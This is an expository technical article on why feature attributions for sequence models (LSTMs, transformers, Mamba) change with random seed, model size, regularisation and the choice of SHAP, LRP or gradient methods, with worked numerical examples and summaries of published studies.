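# How model size, regularisation and training settings affect the stability of feature attributions for sequence models

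## Sequence models, their training settings and feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each element of the input contributed to the output. In a sequence model the input is an ordered series, such as the words of a review, the diagnoses in a medical record, the bases of a DNA strand or the samples of a heart signal, so each position in the series gets a score. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that analysts apply them after training without changing the model.

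Suppose a hospital's model takes a patient's history as a list of events (pneumonia, sleep apnea, myocardial infarction, diuretics, foot pain) and predicts an 80% risk of a complication within 30 days. The attribution method ranks the myocardial infarction first. The hospital then retrains the same network on the same records and changes only the seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training. Test accuracy and this patient's predicted risk stay the same, but pneumonia now ranks first and the infarction fourth.

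The patient is invented, and the event names come from the synthetic claims records that Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) built for testing attributions in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*. Experiments have found the same effect in trained models. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained small text classifiers with ten different seeds each, on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records from the MIMIC database. The accuracy of their convolutional networks had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across seeds. Yet on average 40–60% of the most important words changed from seed to seed, and the pattern was similar for all three attribution methods they tried. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson,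 Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) studied six tabular tasks, focusing mainly on health records. They report inconsistent explanations when only the seed or the order of the training examples differs.

Such disagreement is possible because models that do equally well on held-out data, the usual test, may still rely on different parts of the input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance.

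### How the networks read a sequence

When the inputs are words or diagnosis codes, all the architectures below first turn each element into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, a systematic review of 84 studies, compares codes to words and a medical history to a sentence, and many of the studies it covers adopted recent language-processing techniques.

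A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the series one element at a time and carries a vector of memory cells, $c_t$, from each step to the next. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the core of the update as

$$z_t=g(W_z x_t+U_z y_{t-1}+b_z),\qquad c_t=i_t\odot z_t+f_t\odot c_{t-1},\qquad y_t=o_t\odot h(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current event, $y_{t-1}$ is the output of the previous step, $g$ and $h$ are usually tanh, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$, with separate weights for each gate. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new event enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory reaches the output.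 A forget gate that stays at 0.99 keeps 82% of what an event added to the memory after twenty further events, while one that stays at 0.9 keeps 12%. A modest difference between the learned forget gates of two LSTMs can therefore determine whether an early diagnosis affects the output at all.

A transformer has no running memory. Each position computes its new vector as a weighted average over the positions it has access to:

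$$\text{output}_t=\sum_s \alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The query $q_t$, key $k_s$ and value $v_s$ are three linear transformations of the vectors at positions $t$ and $s$, and $d$ is the length of the key. The attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ are positive and, for each $t$, add up to 1 over $s$. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which computes several such averages in parallel, called heads. Since an average ignores order, the network also needs an encoding of position.

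*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a current example of a medical sequence model, trained on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. Its vocabulary has 1,258 tokens, mostly diagnoses. The model encodes the patient's age instead of position, and a mask restricts each position to earlier events. After a systematic screen of model sizes, the team chose embeddings of 120 numbers, 12 layers and 12 heads, for a total of 2.2 million weights. They report that other choices gave qualitatively similar results. In this field, predictive performance commonly narrows the choice of model size to a range, and researchers pick a size within it.

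A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the sequence. A filter of width 3 takes a weighted sum over three neighbouring elements, adds a constant and passes on the result if it is positive. Because the same weights apply at every position, the filter can detect a phrase or a DNA motif wherever it occurs. Two events thirty positions apart, however, can interact only in a later stage that combines the filter outputs. Madhyastha and Jain used filters of widths 1, 3, 5 and 7 in their text classifiers.

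### Training settings

Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss $L$ (a measure of the error on the batch) and moves every weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form, with weight decay, the step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\; w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}-\eta\lambda w$$

The choices fixed before or during this process are the training settings:

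- Size covers the number of layers and the lengths of the vectors. In an LSTM the main figure is the hidden size, the length of $c_t$. With a hidden size of 128 and embeddings of 300 numbers, one LSTM layer has about 220,000 weights.
- Regularisation is anything that discourages the network from fitting accidents of the training data. Weight decay, $\lambda$ above, pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Dropout switches off a random share of the units during training.
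- The learning rate $\eta$ is the length of the step.
- Batch size is the number of examples behind each step. Small batches give a noisier estimate of the right direction.
- Training length is the number of steps, or of epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. With early stopping, training ends once performance on separate validation data stops improving.
- Initialisation is the rule for drawing the starting weights.
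- The seed determines the actual random draws: the starting weights, the order of the examples and the units that dropout removes.

Papers that explain a clinical model with attributions often list its training settings without comment. The organ-failure model in *A Real-Time Dynamic Warning Method for MODS in Trauma Sepsis Patients* used seed 42, a learning rate of 0.00001, weight decay of 0.001, batches of 4,096 and at most 300 epochs, with early stopping after 30 epochs without improvement. Its optimiser was AdamW, a variant of the step above that rescales the gradient for each weight. Here $\eta\lambda$ is $10^{-8}$, so ten thousand steps of decay shrink a weight by only 0.01%. The effect of a weight decay of 0.001 therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Reporting the seed helps another team repeat the run, but it doesn't show which features would rank highest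 with a different seed.

### SHAP and background data

The most common attribution method in this literature takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to model inputs under the name SHAP. Let $F$ be the set of $M$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

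$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In words: add the features one after another in every possible order, note how much the output changes when $i$ arrives, and average.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when tokens A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. A can be added to two subsets, the empty set and $\{B\}$, each with weight $0!\,1!/2!=\tfrac12$. Adding A to the empty set leaves the output at 0, while adding it to $\{B\}$ raises the output from 0 to 1. So $\phi_A=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.5$, and B also gets 0.5 by symmetry. As required, the scores add up to 1, the change in output when both tokens are added to the empty set.

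Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so a missing feature needs a replacement value. SHAP takes these values from background data, a set of reference examples, and defines $v(S)$ as the average output when the features outside $S$ take their values from those examples. In the two-token model, suppose half of the background patients have B and none has A. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$ as before, but $v(\{A\})=0.5$, because half of the background patients supply the missing B, while $v(\{B\})$ is still 0. The scores become $\phi_A=\tfrac12\cdot0.5+\tfrac12\cdot1=0.75$ and $\phi_B=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot0.5=0.25$. A now looks three times as important as B, although the model and the patient are the same as before.

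Both pairs of scores are valid. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that the background distribution is part of what the method estimates, so changing the background changes the quantity being estimated. In practice the background set is small. Cheong and colleagues used 300 training records, and Hwang and colleagues used 100, which they describe as the usual number in the official SHAP tutorials. Filling in features from this set also treats them as independent, an assumption Lundberg and Lee make explicit. The assumption suits medical histories poorly because it can produce patients who take a drug for a disease they do not have.

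Exact computation is impractical for all but short inputs. A history of 30 events has $2^{29}$ subsets to evaluate for each event, more than 500 million. SHAP is therefore a family of approximations, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) divides into methods that work with any model and methods for particular model types. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, evaluates a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Deep SHAP, which is designed for neural networks, passes contributions backwards layer by layer.

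Sampling makes attributions vary between runs even when the model is unchanged. Hwang and colleagues give an example from German Credit, a small tabular dataset, in which a transformer for tabular data confidently rejects a loan applicant. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account and credit history as the top three.

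### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach that needs no background data or sampling. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues developed the method on images, but it can also be used on other data. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to a convolutional network that classifies texts.

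If input $j$ has activation $a_j$ and reaches neuron $k$ through the weight $w_{jk}$, the basic rule with its stabilising term is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_i a_i w_{ik}\bigr)}\,R_k$$

If a linear neuron with no constant term has input activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1, the inputs contribute 3 and −2 and the output is 1. With $\epsilon=0$, each input's relevance equals its contribution. With $\epsilon=0.25$, the denominator grows from 1 to 1.25, and the inputs receive relevance 2.4 and −1.6. These add up to 0.8, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.2.

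The $\epsilon$ term limits the relevance scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.4, the contributions are 3 and −2.8, which sum to 0.2. If a relevance of 1 still arrives from the layer above, the rule assigns 15 and −14 without $\epsilon$, but about 6.7 and −6.2 with $\epsilon=0.25$. The effect is often milder in practice because the arriving relevance shrinks along with the neuron's activation. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, model this relevance as the activation times a constant. Arras and colleagues note that a large $\epsilon$ tends to keep only the most salient factors. The gates of an LSTM and the attention layers of a transformer need separate rules because they multiply signals together.

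### Gradients and attention weights

The gradient of the output with respect to an input measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that input. Gradient times input multiplies the two, and for a token it sums the products over the numbers in the embedding. In a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. The method can fail badly once the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

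Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, as Shapley values do, but the two methods can divide this total differently among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley rule gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, which seems right. Because the methods can disagree, a comparison between two trained models has to use the same attribution method for both.

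"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values meet this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can violate it because it works through the individual weights. It is less clear how much this matters in practice when networks are retrained, since two retrained networks rarely compute exactly the same function.

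Attention weights, the $\alpha_{ts}$ above, are available from any network with an attention layer, and many papers treat them as importance scores. They have no sign, so they don't show whether an event raises or lowers the risk, and they do not add up to the prediction. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they explain anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retrained a text classifier with eight seeds to measure how much attention varies when nobody deliberately manipulates it. The weights hardly changed on sentences from film reviews, but on hospital records labelled for diabetes, the weights for the negative class were fairly arbitrary.

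### Where a difference can come from

Two attributions for the same patient can differ because of the training data, the trained model or the explainer (the attribution method and its settings). For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is $\phi_j=w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, where $x_j$ is the patient's value, $E[x_j]$ is the average over the explainer's background data and $w_j$ is the trained model's weight. A new sample of training records would change $w_j$, but changing the random seed would hardly affect it, because a linear model trained to convergence normally reaches the same weights from any starting point. A deep network generally reaches different weights from different starting points, and its size, regularisation and learning rate all affect which weights it reaches.

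Experimenters separate the sources of randomness by changing one at a time. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) applies this method to predicted risks, using logistic regressions and small neural networks on simulated patients and on the clinical dataset GUSTO-I. One arm of the experiment draws a new sample of training data for every refit, while the other keeps the data fixed and changes only the seed. Treatment decisions changed mostly for patients whose predicted risk was near the treatment threshold, and they changed less often with more data and fewer sources of randomness.

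Hwang and colleagues study attributions using one seed for training and another for drawing the background data. Changing only the training seed shows how much attributions differ between trained models (model variation), while changing only the background seed shows how much they differ because of random sampling in the explainer (explainer noise). Model variation was generally larger on their smaller tabular datasets, of 392 and 988 records. Explainer noise was larger on the datasets of about 45,000 records, so careful retraining would have done little to help an analyst who ran SHAP once on them with 100 background rows.

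## How the architecture enters the attribution scores

Some attribution methods need only a model's outputs. Occlusion, for example, replaces one element of the input with zeros and records how much the output changes. Occlusion and Kernel SHAP each follow the same procedure for an LSTM as for a transformer. Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) go through the network's own operations, and LRP requires choosing how each kind of operation passes credit back. The basic LRP rule covers weighted sums, but it doesn't cover products of quantities that both depend on the input, which sequence models also compute.

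### Gates in an LSTM

When an LSTM reads an event, its input gate multiplies the new signal. Let $z_s$ be the sum that enters the signal's tanh and $z_g$ the sum that enters the gate's sigmoid $\sigma$. The product is

$$a_p=\tanh(z_s)\cdot\sigma(z_g)$$

Multiplying a signal of 0.5 by a gate of 0.8 gives 0.4. Setting either factor to zero removes all of it, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to split the credit between them. Arras and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the relevance $R_p$ that arrives at the product. The last two columns show the gate's share and then the signal's share for $R_p=1$.

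| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | $z_g=2,\ z_s=0.5$ | $z_g=2,\ z_s=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP-prop | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| LRP-abs | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
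| LRP-half | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

One argument for LRP-all is that the inventors of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information without being information themselves. A second, mathematical argument assigns relevance to whichever factor has to change to get from the nearest point where the product is zero to its actual value. Because a sigmoid never reaches zero, the nearest such point has $z_s=0$ and leaves the gate unchanged. Only the signal has to change, so it receives all the relevance. This argument is exact if the signal passes through unchanged or through a rectifier, and approximate for tanh, which flattens out.

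LRP-all also gives a simple account of how relevance travels back in time. If the signal depends only on the current event, then an event $T$ steps before the end receives

$$R_{t-T}=\Bigl(\prod_{k=0}^{T-1}f_{t-k}\Bigr)\,a_{p,\,t-T}\;c$$

where the $f$ are the forget gates, $a_{p,\,t-T}$ is what the event wrote into the memory and $c$ is the same for all steps. The network shrank the event's contribution by exactly these forget gates on the way forward. If two retrained LSTMs have forget gates near 0.9 and 0.99, LRP-all will therefore score an early diagnosis very differently, and rightly so.

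Arras and colleagues first tested the rules on a bidirectional LSTM with a hidden size of 60, which classified film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the most relevant, and measured the drop in accuracy. LRP-all did about as well as occlusion. The other three LRP rules did hardly better than random deletion.

In the second test, an LSTM with one memory cell and 17 weights read a series of numbers and had to add two of them. The relevance of those two numbers should therefore follow their values, and the other numbers should get none. All 50 networks trained on this task had a mean squared error below 0.0001. Under LRP-all, the first number's relevance correlated with its value at 0.99995, and 99.95% of all relevance fell on the two numbers to be added. Under LRP-half, the correlation was 0.29 and the share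 was 54%.

Across the 50 networks, the share of relevance on the right positions had a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points under LRP-half and 0.05 under LRP-all. All of these networks did the task almost perfectly, so LRP-half made equivalent models look different. When the task was subtraction, which requires the network to remember which number came first, only LRP-all and gradient times input gave both numbers relevance of the right sign and strength. Occlusion put about a quarter of its relevance on the two numbers that mattered.

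However, LRP-all can miss inputs that act only through a gate, as Arras and colleagues showed with a small game. An agent walks along a line collecting coins, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance, because the network had stored it as a signal whose only effect was to open the input gate for later coins. LRP-prop and LRP-half both gave it relevance. Medical histories may well contain events of this kind, such as a kidney disease that matters mainly because it changes what a later prescription means.

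The right rule therefore depends on what training has made the gates do. Even in the arithmetic task, LRP-all's results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. The team guesses that larger networks also use the gates to store the numbers. If so, changing the hidden size can make the same LRP rule less suitable without changing accuracy.

### When contributions cancel

Rules that send relevance into a gate can also be numerically unstable when the contributions to the gate's sum nearly cancel. Suppose a gate receives relevance 1, and two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to its sum $z_g$. The basic rule divides by the sum, 0.1, so the inputs get scores of 30 and −29. If retraining changes the second contribution by about 3%, to −2.8, the sum doubles to 0.2 and the scores roughly halve, to 15 and −14.

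The gate's value barely changes when its sum rises from 0.1 to 0.2, since $\sigma(0.1)=0.525$ and $\sigma(0.2)=0.550$. An ordinary neuron with a tanh or a rectifier mostly avoids the problem of dividing by a sum near zero, because the relevance that reaches it usually shrinks with the sum. A sigmoid gate with a sum of zero is still half open, and LRP-half assigns it half of the product's relevance however close to zero the sum is. LRP-all avoids the problem because it assigns the gate no relevance. LRP-prop has its own denominator, $z_g+z_s$, which can also approach or reach zero. Arras and colleagues had to set its stabiliser to 0.2 in the film-review test, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

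A stabiliser of $\epsilon=0.1$ raises the two sums to 0.2 and 0.3:

| Second contribution | Scores, $\epsilon=0$ | Scores, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 30 and −29 | 15 and −14.5 | 0.50 |
| −2.8 | 15 and −14 | 10 and −9.3 | 0.33 |

The first input's scores in the two models now differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. However, half of the relevance disappears in one model and a third in the other, so the scores no longer add up to the relevance that arrived. With $\epsilon=1$ the first input would get similar scores in the two models, 2.7 and 2.5, but more than 80% of the relevance would be gone in both. A large stabiliser can therefore make retrained models look alike by discarding most of the relevance that the explainer was supposed to distribute.

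One can also change the network. Arras and colleagues proposed an LSTM in which the other gates receive only the memory's own output. Its forget gate is always 1 and everything written to the memory is positive, so old events don't fade and contributions can't cancel each other. They expect this simpler LSTM to solve many of the same problems, though it may need more memory cells.

### LSTMs with known workings

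When a trained LSTM receives odd scores, it is hard to tell whether the method is at fault or the model really is odd. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, got round this by training nothing and setting every weight by hand. The study built four networks for tasks on strings of symbols:

- The first decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It has a single memory cell, which goes up for each a and down for each b.
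- The second looks for any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. It keeps seven counters.
- The third does the same task by simulating a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. It overwrites its memory at every step.
- The fourth predicts the next closing bracket by keeping a stack of the brackets still open.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao then applied occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, with the LRP-all rule for gates. None of the five methods gave the expected scores on all four networks. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations on one network, the a-and-b counter.

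The two pair-finding networks are the most instructive because they give the same answer for every string. For the input aacb, the evidence is the two a's and the b. On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP scored only the last symbol. On the counter network, LRP again gave a score only to the b, because the a's allow a later b to count but do not add to the counters that decide the output. This resembles the moneybag case, although the counter network's gates stay open throughout.

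Occlusion failed in a different way. On the counter network, it gave each a in aacb a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other to complete the pair. Hao didn't test SHAP, which handles redundancy better because it considers subsets of symbols. If absent symbols are deleted, the exact Shapley values for this task are 2/3 for the b, 1/6 for each a and 0 for the c. On the automaton network, replacing a symbol with a vector of zeros resets the hidden state to what the network treats as its starting state, so occluding one symbol also erases everything before it. The architecture's response to a missing element therefore affects even a method that uses only outputs.

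Hao measured this by repeatedly removing the top-scored symbol until no pair was left. A good method reaches that point after removing a small part of the string.

| Method | Counter network: % removed | Automaton network: % removed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
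| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and was no better than chance on the other. Someone who saw only the networks' predictions could not have known which case applied.

Saturation accounts for several of the failures. A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when its input is so large that the curve is flat and the gradient almost zero. The bracket network relies on saturated units, and all three gradient methods gave only zero scores for it, but LRP highlighted the matching bracket. Hao judged the plain gradient the worst of the five methods overall.

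LRP had trouble with saturated gates in the a-and-b counter. After reading aabb, the counter is back at zero. When LRP divides relevance between the next symbol and the old memory, a memory of zero has contributed nothing, so all four earlier symbols get a score of zero. If the gates are not quite fully open, a small remainder stays in the memory and some relevance gets through. Hao varied the constant $m$ that holds the gates open and scored 1,000 random strings, each with a stretch at the start that contains equally many a's and b's:

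| $m$ | Gate value $\sigma(m)$ | Accuracy (%) | Strings with that stretch blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The networks from $m=7$ upwards are equally accurate, but their attributions go from mostly present to almost entirely missing. The stabiliser $\epsilon$ in the LRP formula contributes to this by reducing the scores of symbols before the zero point to a fraction $|c|/(|c|+\epsilon)$ of what they would otherwise be, where $c$ is the value left in the memory. Hao used $\epsilon=0.001$. At $m=12$ the value left averages about 0.000003, so only about 0.3% of the score remains.

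Saturation affected integrated gradients less than gradient times input, but the results were still inconsistent. Hao varied a scaling constant $u$ in the counter network, where each counter step has size $\tanh(u)$. For $u=8$, 16 and 64 the steps differ by less than 0.001, so the networks behave almost identically on every string. Gradient times input was zero from $u=8$ on. Integrated gradients gave scores at all three values, but the scores were visibly different. This doesn't strictly break the rule that identical functions get identical integrated gradients, because the three networks aren't quite identical.

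Integrated gradients evaluates the network at points on a path between a vector of zeros and the real input, and no string produces those points. Networks that agree on the data can disagree along this path, which is why their attribution scores can differ so much. At 5% of the way, a step is $\tanh(0.4)=0.38$ for $u=8$ and $\tanh(3.2)=0.997$ for $u=64$. Held-out accuracy does not measure how a network behaves in that region, so retrained models can differ there too.

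These are tiny networks, and Hao saturated them on purpose. How saturated a trained LSTM's gates become depends on its weights, and so partly on weight decay. The 2020 results show that each failure is possible, but not how often it happens in a model of hospital records, for example.

### Attention layers

The output of an attention layer is a sum of products $\alpha_{ts}v_s$, in which both the attention weight and the value depend on the input. As with a gate, an attribution rule can treat the weight as a constant or pass relevance through it as well. If $\alpha_{ts}$ is treated as a constant, all relevance goes to the values, and an event gets no credit for increasing the attention weight on another event. The AttnLRP rules (Achtibat et al., 2024) also pass relevance to the queries and keys.

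Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that AttnLRP and its predecessors never assign relevance to the encoding of position. In the simplest design the network adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$, and the basic rule can divide the relevance of the sum between them:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon},\qquad z_i=P_i+E_i$$

If one entry of the embedding is 0.6 and the matching entry of the position vector is 0.2, a quarter of the relevance at that entry belongs to the position. Reporting only the token's part drops that quarter, so the scores no longer add up to the output. Delphi-2M, the disease model, encodes a patient's age instead of position, so the missing part would be the relevance of age.

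Many current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector in every layer by an angle proportional to the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation in each layer as a separate input, which receives half of the relevance that arrives at the rotated query and half of what arrives at the rotated key. They then add up the token's relevance and the positional relevance from all layers, counting only positive amounts so that negative amounts in some layers don't cancel positive ones in others. Because the final scores are never negative, they can't show that an event lowered the predicted risk.

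They tested the method by masking tokens in order of relevance and measuring how well the model's prediction held up. On LLaMA 2 with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.779 on one such measure, the new method 0.796, and positional relevance alone 0.771. On LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights, answering multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, the scores were 0.365, 0.377 and 0.374 in the same order. The new method's gains are modest, but position alone did nearly as well as the tokens on LLaMA 2 and slightly better on LLaMA 3, so AttnLRP had left out a good deal of usable signal. The new method's advantage was less uniform on images, where AttnLRP was ahead in half of the comparisons that masked the most relevant patches first.

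### State-space models

A state-space model carries a running memory, as an LSTM does, but updates it with a linear step:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, which lets the model select what to keep. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input, checked layer by layer whether relevance stayed constant as it was propagated backwards through the model, and found three places where it did not.

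Three components of a Mamba block can inflate gradient-times-input relevance scores. The first is the SiLU activation function, $y=x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x=1$ its output is 0.731, but its gradient times its input is 0.928, so relevance grows by 27% as it passes through. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant removes the excess. The second is the state-space step, where the dependence of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ on the input adds a similar excess, and treating them as constants again removes it. The third is the gate, which multiplies the state-space output $z_A$ by a factor $z_B$ computed from the same input. After the first two corrections, both factors are proportional to the input, so their product is quadratic and gradient times input counts the relevance twice. MambaLRP halves the result, giving each factor half of the relevance.

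To measure faithfulness, the team removed input elements from least to most relevant, then in the opposite order, and took the difference between the areas under the two output curves. Random attribution scores give a difference of about zero. The full method reached 1.98 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 4.72 with an image model on ImageNet. Leaving out the rule for the state-space step reduced these values to 0.58 and 0.14, while leaving out the SiLU rule barely changed them.

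They also tried the equivalent of LRP-all for the gate, treating $z_B$ as a constant so that $z_A$ gets all the relevance. The score fell from 1.98 to 1.58 on SST-2 and from 4.72 to 3.59 on ImageNet. Arras and colleagues found the reverse for LSTMs, where an equal split did little better than chance. The difference between the gates probably explains much of this. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a signal passes through. Mamba's gate is a SiLU, which can grow as large as its input sum and can carry content of its own. It also goes to zero when that sum does, so relevance sent into it doesn't become very large when contributions cancel.

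A general-purpose method can do badly on Mamba. In one test, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights sorted short biographies by medical occupation. MambaLRP scored 7.08 and integrated gradients 1.94. Gradient times input scored −1.43, well below a random ranking, although it had been one of the two best methods in the LSTM arithmetic test.

### Comparing architectures

Few studies directly compare the same attribution methods on two architectures. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, and trained a bidirectional LSTM with a hidden size of 128 on five text datasets. They used three seeds for each dataset and explained 500 test examples per model. They measured agreement between two methods with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, the rankings agree on the order of a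 share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all word pairs, so $\tau=0$ means they agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance.

The table covers film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs where the model predicts whether one follows from the other (SNLI). DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients.

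| Methods compared | Dataset | $\tau$, LSTM | $\tau$, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | IMDb | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| | SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| | SNLI | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP | IMDb | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| | SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| | SNLI | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP are both meant to estimate Shapley values. They ranked about 85% of word pairs in IMDb reviews in the same order on the LSTM, but about 55% on DistilBERT. Only methods with a shared basis, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, agreed moderately well on DistilBERT. Attention weights agreed poorly with every other method on both architectures.

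The pattern makes sense if the methods agree more when a model comes closer to adding up the contributions of individual words. For a purely linear model with one common baseline, all four methods in the table give identical scores. An LSTM that judges sentiment may be close to linear, since a few strongly worded terms often decide the matter. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on combinations of words, and the LSTM's advantage in agreement largely disappears on that task. DistilBERT, with its pre-training and stack of attention layers, may combine words even in sentiment tasks. Neely and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their two models differ in size and pre-training as well as in architecture.

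Low values of $\tau$ can also overstate how much the methods disagree, because $\tau$ counts every word, including the many that hardly matter and are ranked almost arbitrarily. In one film-review sentence, the average $\tau$ across all methods was 0.01, yet nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically". Still, a team that explains one version of a transformer with Deep SHAP and the next with Grad-SHAP can expect the full rankings to differ greatly even if the model has not changed.

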